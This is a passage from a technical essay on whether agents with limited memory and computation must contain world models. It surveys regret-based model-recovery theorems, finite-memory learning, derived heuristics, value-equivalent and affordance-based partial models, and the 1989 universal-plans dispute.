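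With goals of depth 10, the average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the agents with the least training and 0.066 for those with the most. With goals of depth 600, the errors were 0.155 and 0.031. Most of the improvement came by depth 50. The remaining error is probably in the agents' own probabilities, since an agent that acts on a mistaken probability will reveal that mistake.

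The agents did not satisfy the theorem's condition. Regardless of training or depth, they had a regret of 1 on some goals, which makes the bound vacuous. Richens and colleagues compared agents by the greatest depth $n$ at which each agent's average regret stayed at or below 0.04. The measurement still worked, and the average error fell roughly as $n^{-1/2}$, the same rate as in the theorem. A low average regret on long goals seems to be enough in practice, at least in an environment this small.

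But each of these agents built an explicit model by estimating the transition probabilities from its training data, then used that model to calculate the best choice. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can extract a model from the choices of an agent that has one. It doesn't test whether an agent that learns without a model ends up encoding one, and it doesn't constrain the agents' memory or time.

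### Low regret compared with what?

The theorem's "bounded" agents have bounded regret, not bounded computation, and their regret is measured against all policies, including those their machines can't run. Suppose the best program that a machine can run achieves a test goal with probability $V_M$, and the best policy without compute limits achieves it with probability $V^*$. The theorem applies only if $1 - V_M/V^*$ stays below some $\delta < 1$. Even the best program that the machine can run may not meet this condition, because $V_M$ could be close to zero on every goal the observer sets.

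The robot that succeeds 60 per cent of the time where the unbounded optimum succeeds 90 per cent has a regret of one third. If its regret is that low on every test goal, the theorem applies, and at depth 101 the bound for a door that opens half the time is about 0.09. But the 60 per cent could also be an average across goals, with the robot matching the unbounded optimum on two thirds of them and always failing on the rest. Its regret on the failed goals would then be 1, and the bound for any transition that those goals test would be infinite.

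The proof deals with each transition separately, so the observer may be able to recover part of a model. Suppose a building has 4,000 doors and the robot can store the probabilities for only 400, so it assumes that each of the rest opens half the time. The observer can recover the 400 stored probabilities. But if one of the other doors opens 90 per cent of the time, the robot will bet that it opens at most 30 times in 50 attempts, and that bet will almost always lose. The robot may be doing as well as any program can with that much memory, but the theorem still doesn't apply to that door.

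The test goals require little computation from an agent that knows the probabilities. It compares $k$ with the number of successes it expects, makes its first move, and then keeps returning to the hall to push. Cifuentes points out in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that the goals have no deadline, so wandering back at random works as well as any route. A penalty for taking too long might make the result false, and most limits on computation matter because time is short.

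A limited agent may also be bad at such goals. A bounded optimum is the best program for a particular mix of tasks, and few delivery robots will ever have to make a door open at most 30 times in 50. Harwood and colleagues consider this class of goals unnatural. If nobody sets such goals, a program that reserves memory for them has less for deliveries, so the best program may fail at all of them and still deliver parcels as well as any program could.

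Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of tasks would also be enough to recover a model. They give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or find an engineer. Its choice shows which option is more likely to succeed. Many varied everyday choices like this might determine the same probabilities as the artificial tests, but Richens and colleagues leave identifying such a set to future work. Until someone does, the theorem can't be applied to an agent just because it has low regret on ordinary tasks.

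### Random policies, simpler goals and average regret

A limited agent might avoid comparing the two outcomes by tossing a coin. If it picks one at random and then makes all its attempts, it succeeds exactly half the time, because the two probabilities add up to 1. Its regret is therefore at most one half on every test goal, even compared with a policy that always succeeds, although its choices contain no information about the door.

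Cifuentes proves that the dividing line is a regret of one half. If a randomising agent's regret is below that on every test goal, an observer can still recover the transition probabilities, and the error still shrinks as the goals get deeper. The bound on the error is weaker than for a deterministic agent. With 50 attempts at a door that opens half the time and a regret of 0.1, it is 0.12 instead of 0.07.

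Cifuentes also requires the agent to be good only at simpler goals. In the original proof, the goal "at most $k$ openings in 50 attempts" stands for a list of every acceptable sequence of successes and failures. Across both alternatives there are $2^{50}$ sequences, more than $10^{15}$, so a machine could not feasibly read the goal in this form. Cifuentes uses goals with just two sequences, like those in the experiment, in which the door opens $r$ times in a row or sticks $s$ times in a row.

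The robot's door opens seven times in a row with probability 0.21, sticks on a single attempt with probability 0.20, and opens eight times in a row with probability 0.17. An optimal robot therefore prefers seven openings to one failure, but one failure to eight openings. From these two choices alone, an observer can infer that the door opens between 79.7 and 81.2 per cent of the time. For deterministic agents with regret below one half on such goals, the error falls as $(\log n)/n$, which is faster than the general bound above. The goals' length grows only in proportion to the number of attempts, so a small machine could at least read them.

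Nayebi replaces the requirement of low regret on every goal with low regret on average, which suits limited agents better because it allows some complete failures. His proof starts with a single bet between two outcomes with probabilities $\tfrac12 + m$ and $\tfrac12 - m$. If the agent backs the less likely outcome with probability $w$, its regret is

$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

When the two outcomes have probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, the fraction is 2/3, so an agent with a regret of 0.1 backs the wrong one 15 per cent of the time. Mistakes on nearly even bets cost little and reveal little, so Nayebi considers the bets where $m$ is at least some margin $\gamma$. On these, $w$ is at most $\delta/c(\gamma)$, where $c(\gamma) = 4\gamma/(1+2\gamma)$. Averaging over all transitions and all values of $k$, he shows that an agent with an average regret of $\bar\delta$ allows an observer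 to recover the transition probabilities with an average error of at most

$$\frac{t_\gamma}{\sqrt N} + \frac{\bar\delta}{c(\gamma)} + O\!\left(\frac1N\right), \qquad t_\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}}.$$

More attempts shrink the first term but not the second, which is always larger than $\bar\delta$. Deeper goals can compensate for regret that stays below 1 on every goal, but not for average regret.

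The average regret also has to be lower than an agent could achieve without knowing anything about the environment. In an environment with 20 states, the probabilities of the 20 possible next states add up to 1, so the average transition probability is 0.05. An agent that knows nothing could always bet on "at most $k$". For a transition with probability $P$, this bet is wrong for roughly a fraction $P$ of the values of $k$ and nearly always right for the rest, so in long tests the agent's average regret is about 0.05. Nayebi's bound is consistent with this, since an observer who guesses that every probability is zero also has an average error of 0.05. In a building with 1,000 rooms, the same agent would have an average regret of about 0.001. In a large environment, then, an average regret of 0.01 may not show that a limited agent has learned anything about its environment.

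### When memory is too small

So far the agent has been able to see the current state. Cifuentes extends the measurement to agents that can't, provided the goals still refer to the true states. Such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has, because after its first move it only has to move at random until it has made enough attempts. Nayebi's tests refer only to what the agent will observe. In each test, the agent bets on whether a certain observation will follow a fixed sequence of actions.

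An observer can learn from one such bet only whether the agent should consider the observation's probability above or below one half. Nayebi gives two environments in which the probabilities differ but, given the same history, the best bet on every test is the same. To recover the probabilities, the observer has to offer the agent a choice between the test and a lottery with a known chance of success, and vary that chance. With $K$ evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of $\bar\delta$, the mean squared error is at most $2\bar\delta + 1/(4K^2)$. For ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15.

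His theorem about memory is the most useful one for limited agents. Suppose the agent aliases two histories that end in the same observation, so that it must bet in the same way after both. If some test has a probability of at least $\tfrac12 + \gamma$ after one history and at most $\tfrac12 - \gamma$ after the other, whatever the agent does is wrong after one of them. Let $q$ be the probability that a randomly drawn pair of histories and a randomly drawn test conflict in this way. Then the agent's average regret satisfies

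$$\bar\delta \;\ge\; q \cdot \frac{c(\gamma)}{2}.$$

For example, the robot that can't tell the white hall from the white lab starts in the kitchen, moves right once or twice, and forgets which. The observer then asks it to bet on whether it will see white after moving left. If it moved right once, it is in the hall, so moving left takes it back to the kitchen and it won't see white. If it moved right twice, it will see white with probability 0.8. Here $\gamma$ is 0.3, $c(\gamma)$ is 0.75 and the two histories always conflict, so the average regret is at least 0.375. Always betting against white gives exactly that average. This bet always wins after one move, so its regret is 0. After two moves it wins 20 per cent of the time, while betting on white would win 80 per cent, so its regret is 0.75.

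Nayebi uses the theorem to show that an agent with low regret must have memory that separates such histories. The same inequality shows that an agent whose memory is too small to separate them must have regret. The theorem measures regret against an optimum that uses the full history, so such an agent has regret even if it makes the best possible use of its memory.

For example, suppose an agent sees three random bits but can store only one bit. It must then give the value of one of the three, chosen at random. An agent that remembered all three would always be right. If the agent stores the first bit, it is right whenever the question is about that bit and half the time otherwise, so it succeeds with probability $\tfrac13 + \tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac23$. It does better to store the majority value and give that as its answer to any question. That answer is always right when all three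 bits agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and is right for two of the three bits otherwise, so the agent succeeds with probability $\tfrac14 + \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac23 = \tfrac34$.

No other one-bit memory can beat this. With two memory states, the agent has at most two sets of answers to the three possible questions, and each set is completely right for only one of the eight strings. For each of the other six strings, at least one of the three answers is wrong, so the agent gets at least 6 of the 24 string-question pairs wrong. The same argument gives the best result for other memory sizes.

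| Memory | A best rule | Success | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Guess | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 bit | Store the majority | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 bits | Store any two of the bits | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| 3 bits | Store everything | 1 | 0 |

Each of these agents has zero regret within its class, but only the last one remembers the whole string. If the agent with one bit of memory has recorded that most of the bits are ones, the string could be 111, 110, 101 or 011, and an observer can't tell which from the agent's behavior.

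Nayebi's inequality also gives the right answer here. Among the strings with a majority of ones, we can pair 111 with 110 and 101 with 011, then pair the remaining four strings the same way with zeros and ones swapped. The two strings in each pair share a memory state, and for a randomly chosen pair and question their correct answers differ half the time, so $q$ is $\tfrac12$. The correct answers are certain, so $\gamma$ can be as close to $\tfrac12$ as we like and $c(\gamma)$ approaches 1. The forced regret is $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$, exactly that of the majority rule.

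Low but non-zero regret still constrains what a limited agent remembers. If its average regret is 0.05 and we count only conflicts with a margin of at least 0.25, $q$ can be at most 0.15. An agent with less regret on a set of tests can have lost fewer of the distinctions that matter for those tests. But the theorem allows memory to be any function of the history, however hard to compute, so it gives no lower bound on the regret of an agent with plenty of memory but too little time to work out what to store.

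### Lookup tables and poor planners

Even when a limited agent has low regret, the theorems don't show that it reasons with a model. Suppose an engineer works out the correct first move for every test goal and stores the answers on a chip. For the hall door with ten attempts, the chip outputs "right" for every $k$ up to 7 and "left" from 8 onwards. An observer who queries the chip finds the switch at 8 and recovers the probability 0.8, exactly as with a planner, so this lookup table contains a world model in the theorem's sense.

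However, the chip can't use the model for anything else. If the engineer didn't include the goal of reaching the lab within two moves, the chip can't handle it. A program that stored the number 0.8 could calculate that at least one of two pushes succeeds with probability 0.96. Nayebi's theorem about memory doesn't rule out lookup tables either, since a table that lists a bet for every memory state and every test would satisfy it.

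An agent can also have a good model and fail the theorem's condition because it plans badly. The rules of chess take up a tiny fraction of 8 megabytes and let a program predict the exact board position after any sequence of moves. A chess program on the small computer described earlier can use these rules at every move, but it still has a lot of regret compared with perfect play because it can't search far enough ahead.

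Richens and colleagues note that their procedure may underestimate what such an agent knows, and that examining a network's internal activations could uncover a model that its choices don't reveal. If an agent performs badly because its model of the environment is wrong, but its choices are nearly optimal according to that model, their procedure still recovers the model. When limited computation spoils the agent's planning, high regret doesn't show that it lacks a model.

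## The case that heuristics and partial models are the best a limited agent can do

A lookup table can pass the same tests as a planner. Supporters of heuristics go further and argue that for many machines and tasks, the best program has no world model, or only part of one, because the memory and time a full model needs would be more useful for other things.

Brooks came to this position by building robots. His machines at MIT had layers of simple behaviours that connected sensors almost directly to motors. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and another sent it towards distant places. No layer built a map for the others to use. One of the robots, Herbert, went round offices collecting empty drinks cans. Part of Brooks's argument was that a robot that works out a full description of a room before it moves uses most of its computation on the description, and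 the room may have changed by the time it finishes.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that ignoring information can make judgements more accurate. His best-known example is the heuristic *take-the-best*. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person checks the most reliable clue, such as whether either is a capital, and goes on to the next clue only if the first doesn't separate them. A statistical method that weighs every clue has more numbers to estimate, so when it has few examples to learn from, it partly fits chance patterns in them. But this argument depends on scarce data, and a machine with unlimited computing power would have the same problem if it had only ten examples. Take-the-best also saves effort, and only that advantage bears directly on compute limits.

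Contributors to forums on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, make a similar case about goals. In a rich environment, comparing every possible action takes far too much computation, even for an agent that wants exactly what its training rewarded. Such an agent would mostly follow rules that worked well in the past. Researchers call this *amortised* computation, because the agent does the work of finding a rule once and then uses the rule many times. The agent could still plan occasionally, much as people plan a journey but not each step.

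These arguments are plausible but informal. In a few problems, though, mathematicians have worked out what the best limited program is.

### Controllers too small for an estimator

Suppose a controller has to keep a room near a target temperature. Let $x_t$ be the deviation from the target after $t$ minutes and $u_t$ the controller's correction, so that $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t$, where $w_t$ is a random disturbance with variance 1. The thermometer reads $y_t = x_t + v_t$, where the error $v_t$ has variance 2. The penalty per minute is $x_t^2 + 2u_t^2$, where the first term measures discomfort and the second measures energy use.

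For linear systems like this one, with normally distributed noise and squared costs, the best controller has two parts that an engineer can design separately. An *estimator* predicts the temperature from the equation above and corrects the prediction with each new reading. A *regulator* then acts as if the estimate were the true temperature. In this room, the estimator moves halfway from its prediction to the reading, the regulator corrects half of the estimated deviation, and the average cost is 3. An engineer needs to change only the estimator if the thermometer improves, and only the regulator if energy becomes more expensive. This controller holds a model in memory in the full sense, since the one number it stores is a prediction of the room's temperature.

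Now take that number away. A controller without memory can only apply $u_t = -k\,y_t$ for some fixed $k$, and its average cost works out at

$$\frac{(1+2k^2)^2}{k(2-k)} + 4k^2.$$

Multiplying the larger design's estimator and regulator together gives $k = 0.25$ and a cost of 3.14, but the best choice is $k \approx 0.29$, with a cost of 3.09. The engineer therefore has to choose $k$ by considering the noise and the energy cost together, rather than by compressing the larger design. The resulting controller contains no estimate of the temperature, yet it is only 3 per cent worse than the unbounded optimum, which supports what Kennaway said about thermostats.

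In 1984, David Hyland and Dennis Bernstein derived the general conditions for optimal controllers of a fixed size. For a full-size controller, the engineer solves two separate matrix equations, one for the estimator and one for the regulator. A smaller controller requires four coupled equations, so the engineer can't solve for estimation first and regulation afterwards. This result supports the heuristics view less than the memoryless case does, because if the small controller has some memory, its internal dynamics are a projection of the full model onto fewer dimensions. It therefore still contains a partial model, though one that isn't cleanly separated from the regulator.

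### Acting without memory

In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) asked how well an agent can do if it reacts only to its current observation. They asked this because tracking a belief state takes a lot of computation and data, and usually requires assumptions about the environment, such as how many states it has.

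Their example has two states that look identical and two actions. In each state, one action gives a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives $-R$ and leaves the agent where it is. The rewarded action is different in each state. Suppose $R$ is 1 and each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. An agent that could see the state would always choose correctly, for a total of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. An agent without memory that always takes the same action gets 1 at best on the first step, then loses 1 on every later step, for a total of $1 - 9 = -8$. If it instead chooses by tossing a fair coin at each step, its expected total is 0.

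In the long run, the fair coin is the best rule available without memory. An agent that picks one of the actions with probability $p$ earns $-(1-2p)^2R$ per step on average, which is highest when $p$ is one half. Singh and colleagues point out that the gap between the coin and the best deterministic rule grows without limit as $R$ increases. The gap between the coin and an agent that sees the state also grows without limit. An optimal agent with full observation never needs to randomise, but an optimal bounded agent may have to. A theorem that applies only to deterministic policies, like the original one by Richens and colleagues, can therefore fail to cover such an agent.

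With one bit of memory, an agent can alternate between the two actions. It then loses at most the first payoff and wins every time after that, for a total of at least $-1 + 9 = 8$. Singh and colleagues class this as a policy that changes over time and set it aside because it requires a memory of the time elapsed. But the bit also records the agent's last action, and because each action can lead to only one state, that record is a complete belief state. The best memoryless policy has no information about which state the agent is in, and the best use of the first bit an engineer adds is to store that information.

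In less contrived problems the loss is often smaller. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that policies without memory perform fairly well in many partially observed environments. It also cites a proof by Littman that finding the best such policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it in polynomial time in general. Designing a simple agent can therefore take a lot of computation.

### Judging a door with three memory states

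The most exact results on limited memory come from statistics. Suppose a good door opens on 80 per cent of pushes and a bad one on 20 per cent, and the robot is equally likely to face either. It pushes the door many times and may have to say which kind it is at any moment. With unlimited memory, it counts openings and failures, and its chance of error falls towards zero. Now suppose its memory has only $m$ states. After each push, a fixed rule, which may be random, picks the next state based on the current state and the result.

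Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, found the lowest long-run error that any such rule can approach. An opening is four times as likely with a good door as with a bad one, and a failure is a quarter as likely. Let $\Lambda$ be the ratio between the most and least favourable of these likelihood ratios, here $4 \div \tfrac14 = 16$. If both kinds of door are equally likely, the limit is

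$$P^* = \frac{1}{1+\Lambda^{(m-1)/2}}.$$

For these doors, the lowest possible error rate is 1/5 with two memory states, 1/17 with three and 1/65 with four. The survey *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) sets out the proof. The odds for a memory state are the share of time the robot spends in it if the door is good, divided by the share if the door is bad. When the states are ordered by their odds, neighbouring states can differ by a factor of at most $\Lambda$, which is 16 here, because no single observation gives stronger evidence than that. Three states can therefore span a factor of at most $16^2$, for example from 16 to 1 against a good door to 16 to 1 in favour. At odds of 16 to 1, the robot is wrong one time in 17.

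To get close to the limit, the robot has to ignore most of what it sees. Call its three states "bad", "unsure" and "good". An opening moves it one state up and a failure moves it one state down. The error depends on what it does when it is in "good" and the door sticks, or in "bad" and the door opens. (In "unsure", it tosses a coin if it has to answer.)

| Response to contrary evidence in an end state | Long-run error |
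|---|---|
| Always moves back | 14.3% |
| Moves back one time in ten | 6.9% |
| Moves back one time in a hundred | 6.0% |
| Never moves back | 20% |

Staying in an end state keeps the robot out of the uninformative middle state, but if it never moves back, its first push permanently determines where it ends up. The robot therefore does best by leaving very rarely. Leaving even more rarely is always slightly better in the long run, so no rule reaches 1/17 exactly. Leaving rarely also makes the robot slow to correct a mistake. If the first push misleads a robot that moves back one time in a hundred, it takes 125 pushes on average to leave the wrong end state.

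Wilson (2003), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, adapted this problem to economics by adding a small fixed chance, after each signal, that the person must decide. Her optimal memory shows several biases that psychologists find in people. For example, suppose two robots each have four memory states. One starts in the second state and leans towards "bad", and the other starts in the third and leans towards "good". Both see the door stick once and then open twice. The first robot drops to the bottom state and very probably stays there through both openings. The second drops one state and then rises two, to the top. The same evidence makes each robot more certain of what it already believed, although both follow the best rule for a memory of that size. When signals come in many strengths, Wilson finds that the optimal memory ignores all but the two most extreme.

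This is good evidence that a bounded optimum can be a crude rule for handling information, but weaker evidence that the agent has no model. Wilson shows that the appropriate beliefs in each memory state are those of someone who remembers a particular mix of signals. For the three-state robot, the mixes are two failures, one failure and one opening, or two openings, which make the probability that the door is good 1/17, 1/2 or 16/17. The memory is therefore a coarse version of the Bayesian posterior, even though the robot never calculates one.

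Chatterjee and Hu (2021) studied a related problem in which a limited automaton gathers evidence before deciding. They found that satisfactory simplified rules have the stickiness just described and also stay the same when the environment changes slightly. The second feature matters for models encoded in behaviour, because an observer who sees the same rule in two slightly different environments can't recover the difference between them from the rule.

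Some simple rules use memory poorly. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz compare several rules in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules*. Storing recent observations exactly is wasteful, and the error falls only polynomially with the number of states. For the doors above, remembering the last three results takes eight states, and going by the majority gives an error of 10.4 per cent. Waiting for either four openings or four failures in a row takes nine states and gives an error of 0.9 per cent. A nine-state counter that rarely leaves its end states can get the error below 0.002 per cent.

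The counter's advantage depends on random choices. Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, proved that for any number of states there are problems on which every deterministic rule with that many states is barely better than guessing, while a randomised rule with two states is almost always right. But Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, showed that for any given problem, a deterministic rule needs only a fixed number of extra bits to beat the best randomised one, whatever the memory size. A few extra bits hardly matter to an agent with megabytes to spare, so the need for randomisation is mainly a feature of very small machines.

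### Heuristics derived from a cost of thinking

Limits on memory lead to sticky rules and random choices, while a penalty for each step of thought leads to rules more like Gigerenzer's. Suppose someone has to choose between two gambles. Each gamble has one payoff if a common event happens (probability 0.9) and another if a rare event happens (probability 0.1). Every payoff is equally likely to be 0 or 10 points. The payoffs are hidden, and the person loses half a point for each one they look at.

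Choosing at random earns 5 points on average. If the person looks only at the first gamble's common payoff, takes that gamble if the payoff is 10, and otherwise takes the second gamble unseen, the average rises to 7.25, or 6.75 after subtracting half a point for the look. Reading all four payoffs raises the average to only 7.375, or 5.375 after subtracting 2 points for the looks. The single look is the best procedure. With more gambles, it is best to check their common payoffs one at a time and stop at the first 10. If each look takes away more than 2.25 points, choosing at random is best.

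Falk Lieder, Paul Krueger and Thomas Griffiths studied a richer version of this problem in *An automatic method for discovering rational heuristics for risky choice* (2017). They treated each computation as an action with a penalty, which turns the choice of how to think into a sequential decision problem, then approximated the solution by computer. The method recovered take-the-best, which compares gambles only on their most probable outcome. It also found a rule that psychologists had not described. This rule combines take-the-best with satisficing, much like the procedure in the small example. An experiment in which people clicked on boxes to reveal payoffs supported the main predictions.

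In *Heuristics from bounded meta-learned inference* (2022), Marcel Binz and colleagues limited description length instead. They trained a model to learn decision strategies for a whole class of problems, and penalised it for the number of bits needed to describe its strategy. The heuristic it learned depended on the information it was given in advance. Given the clues' order of importance, the model came to rely on a single clue. Given only whether each clue counted for or against an option, it weighted all the clues equally. Given neither, it learned a weighted combination of the clues.

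In both studies, known heuristics emerged without the researchers writing them in. This is much stronger support than a list of cases where a heuristic happens to work. But, as with the mail sorter, the design relied on knowledge of the environment. A rule that uses only the common payoff is good because common events matter more, which is true because of the distribution of problems the researchers supplied.

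### One task or many

Each of these cases fixes the task in advance, whether it is keeping one room warm, answering one question about the door, or making one class of choices. The world-model theorems, by contrast, assume that the agent faces many different goals. Nayebi writes that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to distinguish internal states that its goals never test. Someone who believes that capable agents need world models can therefore accept every result above and reply that these results concern agents with narrow, fixed tasks.

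Evidence that the robot can rightly ignore for one task may be useful for another. Suppose the robot may also carry a crowbar, which is worth carrying only if the chance that the door is bad exceeds 1 per cent. A robot with a full record can leave the crowbar behind once openings outnumber failures by four, because the chance of a bad door is then 1 in 257. The three-state robot, tuned for the original question, always carries the crowbar because its odds that the door is good never exceed 16 to 1. If the task is to report how often the door opens, the memory has to track that frequency itself, but the mechanism can still be simple. *Estimating a Probability Using Finite Memory* shows that for every randomised machine there is a counter of the same size that moves one step at a time and has no larger mean squared error, whatever the true probability.

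This reply is limited, however, because adding tasks makes extra memory more valuable without giving the robot any. With three states, the robot that faces both tasks still has only three beliefs, and its regret rises. The same problem arose in the three-bit example, where the agent was questioned on more than it could store. For a machine of fixed size, a wider range of tasks could favour a model or just cause more failures.

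### Models of what matters for decisions

There is an intermediate position, on which a limited agent does model its environment, but only the parts and features that affect its decisions. Christopher Grimm and colleagues gave this idea a precise form in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Leaving rewards aside, a model $\tilde P$ is *value equivalent* to the true environment $P$ for a set of value functions if, for each function $v$ in the set and every state and action,

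$$\sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

A value function measures how good each state is for some purpose. The model can be wrong about what will happen, as long as it is right about how good the result will be on average.

In the example of the kitchen, hall and lab, the door sticks one time in five, so a robot that tries to move right from the hall reaches the lab with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays in the hall. If its errand is in the lab, and the kitchen is worth 0, the hall 5 and the lab 10, moving right is worth $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 5 = 9$. A false model in which the robot reaches the lab with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends up in the kitchen also gives 9, so it does no harm on this errand. But if the robot also has an errand that requires waiting in the hall, where the hall is worth 10 and the other rooms 0, moving right is worth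 2 and the false model gives 0. Only the true probabilities give the correct value for both errands.

Each errand adds one linear equation, and the probabilities must sum to 1, so in a building with $n$ rooms, $n-1$ sufficiently different errands determine where an action leads. The dispute about one task or many is therefore a matter of degree. Many false models work for a single errand, but additional errands rule them out until only the true model is left. Grimm and colleagues prove the general version and recommend the principle especially for learners whose models are too small to represent the whole environment. Such a learner can't avoid errors, so it should choose ones that don't change the values it needs. But its model could be badly wrong for a new kind of errand.

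People seem to simplify in a similar way. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2022), Mark Ho and colleagues had participants navigate mazes on a screen and then report how aware they had been of each obstacle. The researchers compared these reports with an ideal planner that picks a simplified map before planning. It picks the map with the highest score, which is how well the resulting plan does in the real maze minus a penalty for each obstacle on the map. Participants were more aware of the obstacles this planner would include, and tended to overlook those that made no difference to the route. The theory doesn't explain how people find the best map, and finding it by this definition would take more computation than planning with the full maze.

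In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), including Richens, connect partial models to the theorem about general agents. Their central notion, an *affordance*, is a situation paired with an action that reliably has its intended result there. Picking up a block is an affordance when the robot's hand is next to it, but not when the hand is across the room. They prove that an agent competent at multi-step tasks built from afforded actions must encode a model of what those actions do, but doesn't have to encode what any other action does. As in the original theorem, the proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other and that at least one state offers two afforded actions.

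The theorem also tolerates some failures. Let $n$ be the depth of the tasks, and let $f$ be the chance that on a given task the agent's probability of success falls short of the optimum by more than $\zeta$. Then for each afforded action and any $\epsilon > 0$, the error of the recovered probability satisfies

$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat P - P| \ge \phi + \epsilon\bigr) \le \frac{\rho^{\,n\epsilon}}{1-\rho}, \qquad \phi = \frac12\sqrt{\frac{1+\zeta}{n(1-\zeta)}}, \qquad \rho = 2\sqrt{f(1-f)}.$$

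With a depth of 100, a permitted shortfall of 0.1 and failures on 1 per cent of tasks, $\phi$ is about 0.055, and the chance of an error above 0.105 is less than 1 in 2,000. If the agent fails on 10 per cent of tasks, the bound on that chance rises to about 1 in 5.

This comes closer to limited agents than the original theorem does, because Khetarpal and colleagues compare the agent with the best agent that has the same affordances. They still don't limit the computation of either agent. They also assume that failures on different tasks are independent, which a limited agent is likely to violate. For example, the robot that could store only 400 of its 4,000 doors fails on nearly every task that involves the others, so averaging over more tests at those doors won't remove the failures.

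A partial model can greatly reduce the number of attempts a search needs. Suppose a robot must take six actions in the right order and has 40 to choose from at each step. Random search needs $40^6$ attempts on average, about 4 billion. If a partial model narrows the choice to five actions at each step, the search needs $5^6$, or 15,625. The search would never succeed if the model left out a necessary action, so Khetarpal and colleagues add a small chance of trying the excluded actions and adjust that chance automatically. For six steps, this precaution multiplies the number of attempts by at most 41, to under 650,000.

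Khetarpal and colleagues tested a partial model on a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks close together. A large language model predicted the result of each action, and the search was limited to four simulations. With three blocks, the search never found a rewarding state when it considered every action. When the language model first listed the afforded actions, the search succeeded after 2.75 simulations on average, and the arm finished the task in five steps. These are averages over only four runs. The partial model also needed slightly more calls to the language model, 43 against 40, because listing the affordances also required calls. The number fell to 16 only when a hand-written program supplied the correct affordances. In a separate test, a perfect simulator replaced the language model's predictions, and wrong affordances still ruined the search. A partial model saves computation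 only if the agent can identify which part of the world it needs to model reliably and with little computation.

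## The case that limits force compression into a reusable model

People who think that limits make models more necessary argue that, for a wide enough range of tasks, a small machine may have room for a model but not for a lookup table of all the answers.

### Counting the answers

Richens and colleagues used an environment with 20 states and 5 actions in their experiment. Suppose an agent in an environment of that size has to handle every test goal with 50 attempts, in which it bets on whether a given transition will happen at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. There are $20 \times 5 \times 20 = 2{,}000$ transitions and 51 values of $k$, which makes 102,000 goals. Each bet is one bit, so a table of these bets takes 102,000 bits.

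As with the hall door, an optimal agent's 51 bets on any one transition change only once as $k$ rises. The agent can therefore store just the value of $k$ at which it switches, a number from 0 to 50, which takes six bits. The 2,000 switch points take 12,000 bits, less than an eighth of the table. Each switch point differs from the expected number of successes by at most one, so dividing it by 50 gives the transition's probability to within 0.02. The stored switch points therefore encode an approximate transition function for the environment, even if the engineer only wanted to save space.

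Other ways of shrinking the table save less. The average transition probability is 0.05, so "at most $k$" is the right bet for about 97,000 of the goals. The table could use that bet as the default and list only the roughly 5,000 exceptions, but each exception needs a 17-bit address, so the list would take about 85,000 bits. The gap widens as the tests get longer. With 100 attempts there are 202,000 bets, while the switch points take seven bits each, or 14,000 bits in total.

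These tests are a tiny part of what the original theorem requires of an agent. In that theorem, a goal can be any list of sequences of sub-goals, and Cifuentes notes in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that the number of goals of depth $n$ grows doubly exponentially. With only ten possible sub-goals, there would be 100,000 sequences of five sub-goals and $2^{100{,}000}$ lists of such sequences, while the transition function would still have 2,000 entries. A limited agent couldn't read most of these goals, so this count exaggerates the pressure on it, but about 5 billion of the goals have just two sequences.

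So far the comparison has been between a model and particular kinds of table. Description length allows a comparison with every possible program. Let $T$ be the list of switch points and $\pi$ the agent's bets on all the test goals, and let $K$ be the length of the shortest program that produces each of them. Then

$$K(T) - c_1 \;\le\; K(\pi) \;\le\; K(T) + c_2.$$

The right-hand bound holds because a program that contains $T$ needs only a short routine, of length $c_2$, to compare $k$ with the relevant switch point. The left-hand bound holds because a routine of length $c_1$ can query any program that makes the bets, find where it switches on each transition, and print $T$. Neither routine depends on the environment's transition probabilities, so however the agent's program works, it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the environment at the resolution of these tests.

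The inequality limits only the program's length. A program that satisfies it need not store $T$ as a list and may take a very long time to run. The inequality also depends on the goals testing every transition. For other goals, the shortest program may contain something quite different from a model, a possibility that was central to a dispute among roboticists in 1989.

### The dispute over universal plans

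Marcel Schoppers proposed in 1987 that a robot in an unpredictable environment should have a *universal plan*, which gives an action for every situation it could meet. In his example, a robot stacks blocks while a baby knocks them over. A robot with a universal plan can respond without stopping to plan again.

In 1989, Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, argued that such plans grow too large. Suppose the robot has $n$ sensors that each read 0 or 1, so that there are $2^n$ situations, and it only has to decide whether to act or wait. There are then $2^{2^n}$ possible plans. The plan has to fit in a circuit, and the number of different circuits with $g$ two-input gates is at most

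$$16^g\,(g+n)^{2g+1},$$

because there are 16 types of gate, and each of the $2g+1$ connections can come from any gate or sensor. With 20 sensors, there are more plans than circuits until $g$ reaches about 31,000. With 30 sensors, this takes about 20 million gates. Most plans need at least that many, and each extra sensor nearly doubles the number.

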